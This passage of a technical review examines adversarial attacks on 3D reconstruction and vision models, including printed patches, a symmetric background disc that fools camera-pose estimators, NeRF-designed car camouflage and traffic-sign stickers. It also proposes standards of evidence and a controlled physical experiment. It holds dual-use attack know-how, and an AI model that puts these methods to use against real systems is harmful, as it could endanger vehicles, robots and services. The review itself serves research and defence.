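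NeRFail is the closest digital counterpart to repainting an object, because it applies one set of surface colour changes to all the photographs. It reliably fooled the Inception v3 classifier only when the changes were easy to see. Even then, only the classifier failed, while the NeRF reproduced the altered surface more or less correctly.

### Between the printer and the model

A digital attacker sets pixel values exactly, but a sticker's colours change several times before they reach the model, first in the printer. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found large colour errors even in the best commercial 3D colour printing. They allowed for shifts of up to 0.15 in each colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 38 levels out of 255, nearly five times the largest change allowed in an attack with ε = 8/255. *TRAP* (2026), a patch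 attack on models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on a computer generally loses its effect once printed. In its method, the attacker prints a colour chart, photographs it, trains a small network to predict how each colour will come out, and optimises the patch using the predicted colours.

Lighting changes the pattern's contrast as well as its brightness. If neighbouring squares reflect light at levels of 200 and 100, halving the light reduces them to 100 and 50, so the difference between them also halves. Athalye and colleagues allowed for brightness from half to double the original. Automatic exposure may compensate, but the camera sets it from the whole frame, so the same sticker can come out darker beside a bright window. White balance then shifts the sticker's colours, and noise reduction may smooth away its finest details. Unless the user locks the settings,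 these changes can combine differently in each of the dozens of photographs in a capture.

JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so stickers with a coarse pattern survive it better. Athalye and colleagues did not model compression. An attacker can design a sticker for it, but doesn't know how strongly the victim's phone or the reconstruction service will compress the files.

Distance reduces how much of the pattern the camera can record. The width of a flat patch facing the camera is

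$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels, W is the real width and Z is the distance. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a patch 30 cm wide spans 150 pixels at 3 m and 45 pixels at 10 m. Many models work on smaller images. If the software reduces a photograph from 1,920 pixels wide to 256, the patch spans only 20 pixels at 3 m and 6 at 10 m. At 10 m each remaining pixel blends a square of the sticker 5 cm across, so any finer pattern disappears. Horváth and Józsa typically needed patches of at least 10 by 10 pixels. If that minimum applied to images of this size, the sticker would be too small beyond 6 m.

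Viewing a patch from the side narrows it further, by half at 60 degrees. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured the effects of distance and angle with real prints. They used an image classifier's own gradients to design patches that would make it give a label of their choice. They attached the patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. The table shows the percentage of photographs in which the classifier gave the chosen label.

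| Distance | Within 15° of head-on | 15–45° | Beyond 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| 1–3 m | 60.7 | 49.0 | 66.9 |
| Over 3 m | 24.7 | 20.2 | No figure |

The overall rate was 45.3 per cent, even though the attacker had the classifier's weights. The 66.9 per cent rate for steep angles at 1–3 m does not fit the pattern. The results pool seven objects, so one or two easy ones may account for that figure.

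Yuan and Zhang also tested the common shortcut of warping the flat patch on a computer and pasting it into images of the clean scene. For steep angles at less than a metre, the shortcut predicted a 59.9 per cent success rate, but the real rate was 0.2 per cent. Horváth and Józsa's simulation is cruder still, because it doesn't warp the patch at all.

A more careful simulation came closer to the real results. Yuan and Zhang built a 3DGS model of each scene, added the patch to the object's surface and rendered it from the positions of the real photographs. The simulated success rate was 46.0 per cent overall, very close to the real rate. But for head-on views from more than 3 m, it was 42.2 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent in the photographs. The study used 3DGS to measure an attack on the classifier, not as the target of the attack.

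Many photographs of a scene may not show the sticker. If someone takes ten photographs of a statue, spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, only two or three will be within 45 degrees of head-on to a sticker on one side. In Horváth and Józsa's simulation, altering two photographs out of ten was not enough. The attacker's chances are better when everyone photographs the scene from the same side, although a passer-by can still block the view.

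COLMAP also has to estimate the camera positions from the photographs. Horváth and Józsa's attack avoids this step because IBRNet receives the positions as input. A sticker with strong contrasts gives COLMAP distinctive points to match between photographs, so it may even make the estimates more accurate. But COLMAP can mistake one part of a repeating pattern for another, which may make them less accurate.

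Finally, other people choose the viewpoints. A NeRFool perturbation designed for one target view had almost no effect at others, even though its attacker could edit every source photograph. Someone who puts up a sticker has to guess both where the victim will take the photographs and where the user will later move the virtual camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes flat patches as highly prone to failure against detectors when the viewpoint varies. Researchers have therefore moved towards textures that cover a whole object, such as a vehicle.

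### Expectation over transformation

Attackers deal with many of these obstacles by designing for a range of conditions instead of a single image. Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT). For a classifier, it solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

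Here x is the original texture of an object and x′ is the altered one. Each t is one combination of viewpoint, distance, lighting and printing error, drawn at random from a range T, and t(x′) is the resulting image. P(y\*|t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to y\*, the label the attacker wants. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. Finally, 𝔼 is the average over the random conditions.

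The software can't calculate this average exactly, so at each step it renders the object under 40 sampled conditions and follows the average gradient. Averaging favors changes that help under most conditions over those that help from only one angle. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it is a white-box attack.

Athalye and colleagues designed a toy turtle that the Inception v3 classifier would label a rifle. They 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from various angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and correctly identified it in 2. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects, so the altered surface pattern caused the errors. These results show that a single physical surface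 can fool a classifier from many directions.

With this method, covering a wider range of conditions requires a more visible change. In simulation, the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for 3D objects than for flat images. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) similarly argues that designing patches to print well and tolerate changing conditions invariably weakens the attack. The method also gives no guarantee outside the chosen range. For the printed objects, the furthest camera distance was only 20 per cent greater than the nearest.

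Reconstruction is a harder target than classification because the model combines the photographs. The classifier judged each picture of the turtle separately, so the 18 failures did not affect the 82 successes. In a reconstruction, photographs in which the pattern has little effect can help to correct the others. An attacker would therefore have to average over whole sets of photographs:

$$\max_{\mathbf{p}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t_1,\dots,t_N}\Big[D\Big(R\big(t_1(\mathbf{p}),\dots,t_N(\mathbf{p})\big),\ R\big(t_1(\mathbf{p}_0),\dots,t_N(\mathbf{p}_0)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

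where R is the render that the model produces from N photographs, **p**₀ is an ordinary sticker, and D is the difference between the two renders outside the sticker. With a feed-forward model, an attacker who has the weights could compute the gradient of this expression directly. With a per-scene model, each sample would require a complete fit. Horváth and Józsa's experiments include neither this kind of averaging nor a shared design, so they do not show how much of the effect would remain.

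### A pattern that looks the same from every side

The one-surface constraint matters less if the attacker chooses a goal that suits it. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims to mislead models that estimate camera positions from a few photographs of an object. These models rely heavily on the background, such as the table the object stands on. Ding and colleagues placed the object on a printed disc made of 12 identical wedges. Because the disc looks much the same from many directions, the model estimates that cameras on different sides of the table were all facing the same way.

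The researchers optimised the segment on simulated scenes, using the gradients of DUSt3R, a network that predicts a 3D point for every pixel in a pair of photographs. At each step, the software rendered a random object on the disc from two random viewpoints and adjusted the segment to make the two estimated camera orientations more alike. The software also regularly replaced colours that a printer can't reproduce.

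In the physical test, five industrial cameras around the disc photographed 24 objects from 20 to 50 cm away. The table shows the percentage of camera pairs for which each model estimated the relative rotation to within 15 degrees. The middle column is for an unoptimised disc made from a scan of an ordinary desktop.

| Model | Plain tabletop | Unoptimised disc | Optimised disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R (white-box) | 100 | 32 | 0 |
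| MASt3R | 99 | 45 | 6 |
| RayDiffusion | 79 | 29 | 6 |
| RayRegression | 79 | 27 | 10 |
| PoseDiffusion | 64 | 19 | 14 |
| RelPose++ | 57 | 30 | 20 |

This is much stronger physical evidence than a simulated patch. The optimised disc transferred to five models whose gradients the attack had not used, and the unoptimised disc, made without using any model, still did considerable damage. DUSt3R is a feed-forward reconstruction model, although it outputs 3D points rather than a scene for rendering. In an example with a banana, both the reconstruction and the camera position estimates failed.

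The attack depended on symmetry. In simulated tests with five photographs, DUSt3R got 97 per cent of the pairs right on a plain tabletop, 59 per cent on a pattern optimised for the same goal without the symmetry, and 22 per cent on the optimised disc. Natural patterns that repeat but do not form a kaleidoscope, such as woven fabric and hexagonal tiles, had little effect. Having to use a single surface that works for all cameras therefore limits an attacker, but one who wants the model to confuse the cameras' positions can design for that constraint.

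The setting still favoured the attacker. The disc was 30 or 40 cm wide and filled much of the background in every photograph, under normal indoor lighting. Someone photographing a room would also capture walls and furniture that help locate the camera, and would take dozens of photographs instead of five. Ding and colleagues chose models designed for sparse photographs because classical structure-from-motion needs denser captures, so the results don't apply directly to COLMAP. The natural next step would be to test a model such as NoPoSplat or AnySplat, which reconstructs a scene for rendering without being given camera positions.

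A large kaleidoscope pattern under an object is also easy to notice. *PatchPoison* (2026), which adds a small digital patch to existing photographs to stop others from reconstructing a scene, criticises physical patterns for this reason. It also notes that someone has to print and place them before the victim takes any pictures.

Other recent attacks on mapping and localisation remain digital. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacks a program for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which a robot uses to build a map while tracking its own position, and tests the attack on images from an existing dataset. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) alters the numerical features that a robot uses to recognise a place. A printed object could not alter those features directly.

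### Adv3D: a NeRF that designs camouflage

Some physical attacks use a NeRF to attack another model. In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) used one to design a car whose paintwork disrupts the 3D object detectors of self-driving vehicles. They optimised only the car's texture, because a changed shape would be hard to manufacture. Their method is EOT with a NeRF as the renderer. At each step, the software rendered the car in a random position, pasted it into a photograph from the nuScenes driving dataset, and used the detector's gradients to lower its confidence in every object in the scene.

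The mean average precision of a detector called BEVDet fell from 0.307 to 0.132, but pasting in the same car with normal paintwork already lowered it to 0.234, because the car hid other objects and counted as a false detection. The adversarial paintwork therefore accounts for about 58 per cent of the drop.

The textures transferred well to BEVDet. Those optimised on four other detectors lowered BEVDet's score to between 0.140 and 0.148, doing at least 84 per cent as much additional damage as the texture optimised on BEVDet itself. This is encouraging for an attacker without access to the victim's detector.

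It uses a NeRF only as the attacker's design tool, as in ViewFool, so it is not evidence about attacks on NeRFs. The victim's vehicle runs a detector on photographs of the road from its own cameras and does not use a NeRF.

*Adv3D* also offers little physical evidence. Li and colleagues mention extensive real-world experiments, but all the scores in the paper come from renders pasted into existing photographs, and the only real-world reproduction is in a supplementary video. They acknowledge that the lighting on the rendered car does not match the scene around it, which could weaken the attack on a real road.

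### Printed signs and commercial cars

Traffic signs offer the best comparison between laboratory results and products on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the recognition system of one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work more generally.

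The team selected three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector and that had already transferred between models in physical tests. No code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The team then designed stickers using two public detectors and drove four recent car models past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, each tested in three runs.

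Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7 per cent), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier studies mostly counted individual images, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives in which the car failed to display the sign at the right moment. Even so, the laboratory rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, for both stop and speed limit signs, while one with a published rate of 18.9 per cent hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

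One reason may be that cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if they had detected it for only one second and it had then been out of sight for a minute. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work every time the car could detect it. If the sticker has a 90 per cent chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it will hide the sign throughout only 12 per cent of approaches (0.9²⁰). Consecutive camera images are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 90 per cent.

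But memory can't be the whole explanation. All six attacks failed on the one car that did not store signs in memory, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the public ones used to design the stickers for the attacks to transfer.

One of the three attacks had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this study. The tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so faster driving or worse light could give different results. Reconstruction services also differ from cars because they can process all the photographs together and don't have to react quickly. But like cars, they combine many observations of the same object, and an attacker would usually have to design a sticker using a different model from the one the service runs.

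## What evidence would show that an attack works outside the lab

None of the attacks on neural rendering described so far has a reported test on a commercial product comparable to the traffic-sign study, but the evidence for them varies a good deal. The table compares what each attacker needed and how far each test went beyond the conditions used to design the attack.

| Attack | What fails | What the attacker controls | Unknown to the attacker | Held out from the design | Cost | Physical or commercial test |
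|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRFool+, Fu and colleagues | Generalizable NeRF | Every source view | The user's viewpoint | Viewpoints | Hundreds of gradient steps per scene | No |
| AdvSplat, Qiao and colleagues | Feed-forward 3DGS model | Both source views | Weights and gradients | Viewpoints | 400,000 or 800,000 model runs per scene | No |
| MVAP-G, Song and colleagues | VGGT | Every source view | The scene, until the photographs arrive | Scenes | 20 days of training, then under a second per scene | No |
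| NeRFail, Jiang and colleagues | Image classifier | Every photograph | The victim's fitted NeRF | Viewpoints | One NeRF fit per object, then gradient steps | No |
| StealthAttack, Ke and colleagues | 3DGS scene | One photograph, the starting points and the training noise | The victim's fitted scene | None | Nearly three hours per scene | No |
| Poison-splat, Lu and colleagues | Memory and time for the 3DGS fit | Every photograph | The fitting software, in one test | Fitting software | One stand-in fit per scene | No |
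| Attack on COLMAP, Wang and colleagues | Camera positions | 60 per cent of the photographs | The renderer | Renderers | Gradient steps on a stand-in 3DGS scene | No |
| *PatchPoison* | Camera positions | One corner of every photograph | The renderer | None, but one pattern serves all scenes | Almost nothing | No |
| AdvIRL, Nguyen and colleagues | Image classifier | Every parameter of the NeRF | The classifier's internals | Unclear | About two days per targeted scene | No |
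| *ComplicitSplat* | Object detectors | The scene file | The detectors and the original photographs | Viewpoints and detectors | 36 minutes per scene | No |
| Patches, Horváth and Józsa | Generalizable NeRF | A small square in some or all photographs | Nothing | None | Gradient steps for each set of photographs | Simulation only |
| Kaleidoscope disc, Ding and colleagues | Camera positions | The surface under the object | Five of the six models | Objects, cameras and models | Gradient steps, then one print | Physical only |

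Most of these attackers compute a new change for each scene, so they have no scenes to hold out. Held-out scenes matter when the attacker reuses one design or one trained generator. Two of MVAP-G's four test collections, COCO and CO3D, also supplied training images, which weakens the test. The overlap probably doesn't explain the result, because the generator did about as much damage on the other two collections, ImageNet and LLFF, with Chamfer distances of 1.61 and 1.86 to 1.98.

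### Five levels of evidence

A test becomes more convincing as it gives the attacker less control over what happens to the altered input. Five kinds of evidence, in rough order of strength, are:

1. An unseen model: the attack works on benchmark images against a model whose weights and gradients the attacker did not use. A per-scene model has no weights before the fit, so the equivalent is fitting software that the attacker did not prepare for.
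2. A live service: with the operator's permission, researchers upload altered photographs as a customer would. The service applies its own compression and resizing and estimates the camera positions itself.
3. A physical change: researchers alter the scene, and people who do not know about the attack photograph it with their own cameras.
4. Harm to a system that relies on the result: for example, a robot takes a wrong path, or a detector trained on the renders does worse on real photographs.
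5. A documented incident: someone used the attack on a victim who had not agreed to a test, and the evidence shows that the altered input caused the failure.

An attack does not have to pass through these in order. Researchers can test a sticker on a published model without using a service, and a tampered scene file may never reach a reconstruction service.

The operator's permission matters for practical as well as legal reasons. An attack like Poison-splat could slow down other customers' jobs, and an operator who has agreed to the test can explain what the service did to the photographs. A useful report would give the service's price, its daily request limit, and whether it returns images or the whole scene file, because these details determine which attacks are possible. Qiao and colleagues, for instance, argue that their frequency restriction lowers the cost of querying commercial models,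 but give no price or request limit for any service.

### Where the attacks stand

NeRFool, IL2-NeRF, MVAP-G and Horváth and Józsa's patches have not reached the first level, because each test attacked the model that had supplied the gradients. Song and colleagues write that MVAP-G "poses a serious threat to real-world VGGT deployment". Their results support this for someone who runs the public model on the attacker's photographs, provided the photographs reach the model unchanged. For all four attacks, the next step is to run the altered photographs through a second model. This needs no new attack and very little computing.

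To show that NeRFail, IPA-NeRF and StealthAttack work outside the lab, tests would need a victim who uses different fitting software from the attacker's. The IPA-NeRF attacker would also have to hand over one final set of photographs, and the StealthAttack attacker could not supply the starting points. GaussTrap's attacker fits the scene and publishes it, so changing the fitting software would not matter. GaussTrap still lacks evidence that someone who uses the published scene is harmed as a result.

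AdvSplat has reached the first level by querying the model, although its perturbations barely transfer between models. Its attacker would need an operator willing to process hundreds of thousands of near-identical requests to reach the second level. A more practical study would measure the damage after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests to a published model, then attack a service with the smallest number of requests that worked.

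The two digital attacks on camera positions are much easier to test on a service because they need no queries. *PatchPoison* needs no surrogate model either. It pastes the same small checkerboard into the same corner of every photograph. COLMAP finds strong corner features in the checkerboard, matches them between photographs and treats them as points in the scene. These points stay in the same place in every frame, as if the camera had not moved, while the rest of the scene shifts. This contradiction distorts the estimated camera positions.

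On the eight synthetic NeRF objects, a patch of 12 by 12 pixels lowered the average PSNR from 33.0 to 18.1 dB. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.8 dB. Squares four pixels wide within the patch did the most damage, while squares one or two pixels wide had little effect because they resemble noise. The altered photographs have a PSNR of 39 dB against the originals, but only because the patch covers 144 of 640,000 pixels. Changing half of those 144 pixels from black to white would give about the same score, so anyone who looked at the corner could see the patch.

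PatchPoison reaches the first level only in a limited sense. It uses no model's weights, but it compares patch sizes and patterns on the same software and objects for which it reports results. It leaves learned alternatives to COLMAP, such as DUSt3R and MASt3R, to future work. Testing the attack on a service would take two uploads per scene, one clean and one altered. The attack would fail if the service trimmed the edges of each photograph or took camera positions from the phone's motion tracking instead of from matching points between photographs.

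The evidence is somewhat better for the attack on COLMAP by Wang and colleagues, which worked against two renderers whose gradients it had not used. But both renderers depended on COLMAP, so a real test of whether the attack transfers would use a service that estimates camera positions with different software.

Poison-splat reached the first level when its photographs increased the number of Gaussians in Scaffold-GS, though the effect on memory was modest. For this attack, a service test would also demonstrate the harm, because the victim is the company that pays for the computing. That company could run a clean job and a poisoned job on an isolated machine and compare their memory use, time and cost.

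AdvIRL and *ComplicitSplat* are at the first level for the classifier or detectors, but not for the renderer, which the attacker controls. The closest thing to a service test would use a website that distributes scenes, such as Polycam or SuperSplat, which *ComplicitSplat* names as places to download 3DGS files. With permission, researchers could upload a tampered scene privately, download it again and check whether the hidden appearance survives any conversion or compression. To show harm, they could train one detector on clean scenes and another on tampered ones, then compare the two on photographs of real cars.

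The kaleidoscope disc has the strongest evidence from physical tests. Ding and colleagues printed it, photographed it with real cameras and fooled five models whose gradients they had not used. This evidence falls short of the third level because they set up and calibrated the five cameras themselves and pointed them all at the centre of the disc. In the physical tests, they also measured errors in camera positions rather than the quality of rendered views. Asking volunteers to photograph objects on the disc with their phones, then running the photographs through AnySplat, would fill both gaps.

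Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. An attack that works on one reconstruction service may not work on others, just as the few stickers that worked when Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars worked only on certain cars. A claim about services in general therefore needs tests on several.

### An adequate physical experiment

A physical experiment needs a narrow claim that it could refute. Suppose a team claims that a printed sheet on a wall ruins the reconstruction of everything around it. The team first finds a service that agrees to the test. The team then designs the sheet using its own models and a fixed number of requests to the service, say 1,000, including those spent on abandoned designs. Once the design is final, the team makes no more requests before the test.

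It prints three sheets of the same size on the same paper:

- a blank sheet, which shows how often the reconstruction fails anyway
- the adversarial sheet
- a control sheet, made by cutting the adversarial pattern into small squares and shuffling them, which keeps the same colours and much of the contrast

Ding and colleagues' results show why the patterned control matters. Their unoptimised disc caused most of the damage to DUSt3R, so a comparison with only a plain tabletop would have overstated the effect of the optimisation. They did not test a printed disc with equally strong colours but no symmetry, which would have shown how much any bold pattern contributes.

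For the test, the team chooses 30 places that it did not use in the design, such as a shop front, a statue and a meeting room. At each place, a volunteer photographs the scene once with each sheet, in random order, following the service's normal instructions. The volunteers use their own phones, choose their own viewpoints and don't know which sheet is which or what the study is about. They repeat the three captures in different light, such as in the evening. That makes 180 captures, which is manageable given that Ding and colleagues took at least 120 sets of photographs, five for each of 24 objects.

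A separate person takes reference photographs from positions that the volunteers did not use. The software aligns each reconstruction with these photographs, so that a harmless shift in the coordinate system doesn't count as damage, and then compares the rendered images with the photographs, leaving out the area of the sheet. The team decides in advance that a reconstruction fails if the service returns no scene or the PSNR falls below a stated threshold, and applies this rule to all three sheets. The team counts a sheet as causing a failure at a place only if the reconstruction fails in both kinds of light.

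Each scene counts as one trial. If the reconstruction fails with the adversarial sheet in 18 of the 30 scenes, the failure rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 42 to 75 per cent. Counting 20 rendered views of each scene as 600 separate trials would narrow the interval to 56 to 64 per cent, but would add no information about new places. The team would need roughly 90 scenes to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points.

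Some of those 18 failures have other causes, such as glass, bare walls and blurred photographs. If reconstruction also fails in 15 of the same 30 scenes with the shuffled sheet, the adversarial design has added little. If it fails in only six, the difference is 12 scenes, or 40 percentage points.

Because each place is its own control, the team can also test whether chance could explain the difference. Let b be the number of scenes that fail only with the adversarial sheet, and c the number that fail only with the shuffled one. If the two sheets were equally harmful, each of these scenes would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like the toss of a coin. When b is larger than c, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

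$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose rendering fails in 18 scenes with the adversarial sheet and in six with the shuffled sheet, and five of those scenes are the same. Then 13 scenes fail only with the adversarial sheet (b = 13) and one fails only with the shuffled sheet (c = 1). This gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

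A simulation can't replace the photographs, though it would take less work. Yuan and Zhang point out that standard 3DGS is designed to produce realistic images and may not preserve the fine detail an attack depends on. Even their more careful simulation overstated the success of real patches at longer distances. Loss of detail could also protect a victim who runs a detector on 3DGS renders, because the reconstruction may blur the pattern before it reaches the detector.

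### Defences the attacker did not expect

Once the design is fixed, a second team should choose defences without telling the first. It could run these on the photographs from the main experiment, so nobody would have to visit the 30 places again. Some useful ones are very simple:

- compress and resize the photographs again
- mask posters and other flat prints before estimating the camera positions
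- use a different program to match points between photographs
- add ten photographs in which the sheet is out of view

The second team should also apply each defence to the captures with the blank sheet, because a service can't use a defence that ruins ordinary reconstructions.

An attack needs to be tested against defences that have a plausible chance of stopping it. *ComplicitSplat* largely withstood two published defences, but neither was built for this kind of attack, so their failure is only weak evidence that it is hard to stop. For PatchPoison, trimming 2 per cent from each edge of the photograph would be a suitable test. On an image 800 pixels wide, this removes 16 pixels per side, which is enough to cut off the entire 12-pixel corner patch. An attacker could respond by moving the patch inwards, where people are more likely to notice it.

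For this reason, the team should run a second round in which the attacker knows the defence and has a new request budget of the same size. The first round tests whether the attack works despite ordinary differences between systems, and the second tests whether the defence still works once attackers know about it. The team should report both success rates, because an attack that fails in the first round may succeed in the second.

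### What missing incidents would mean

Qiao and colleagues call it highly plausible that someone will upload altered photographs for others to download, and Song and colleagues warn that these attacks could be misused against self-driving cars and robots. Neither paper describes an actual case.

Records of real cases could appear in public databases of AI incidents or in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. ATLAS also includes exercises by security researchers, so an entry would not necessarily describe a real attack. To establish that an attack occurred, an investigator would need the altered photographs or scene file and would have to show that the system works on a clean version.

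If a thorough search of such records found no attacks, one possible explanation would be that the attacks are too difficult to be worthwhile. Most of them require control over nearly all the photographs or a very large number of queries, and someone with that much access can usually do harm more easily. For example, an attacker who can replace every photograph of a building could supply photographs of a different building instead.

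The other reading is that few important systems yet depend on reconstructions from strangers' photographs, and that nobody is looking for attacks on the ones that do. A failed reconstruction seldom arouses suspicion because the customer assumes the photographs were poor and takes new ones. The service has little reason to keep the old files.

Ordinary quality checks might also miss an attack. In one scene, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of photographs that COLMAP could place from 298 to 7, yet the reprojection error went down. This common quality measure is the distance between where reconstructed points should appear in the photographs and where they actually appear. With only seven photographs left, COLMAP had far fewer observations to reconcile. A service that tracked only this error would have recorded an improvement, but it could have detected the failure by also tracking the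 share of photographs placed.

Services could find out which reading is closer to the truth by keeping a sample of failed jobs, with customers' consent, and checking the photographs for tampering. If inspectors examine n randomly chosen failures and find no attacks, and would recognise a share q of any attacks present, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of failures caused by attacks is roughly

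$$\frac{3}{qn}$$

With 3,000 failures and inspectors who recognise half of all attacks, the limit is 0.2 per cent. That result would support the view that attacks on reconstruction are rare, at least at that service. It would not cover attacks such as ComplicitSplat, where the scene looks normal from most angles and no job fails.
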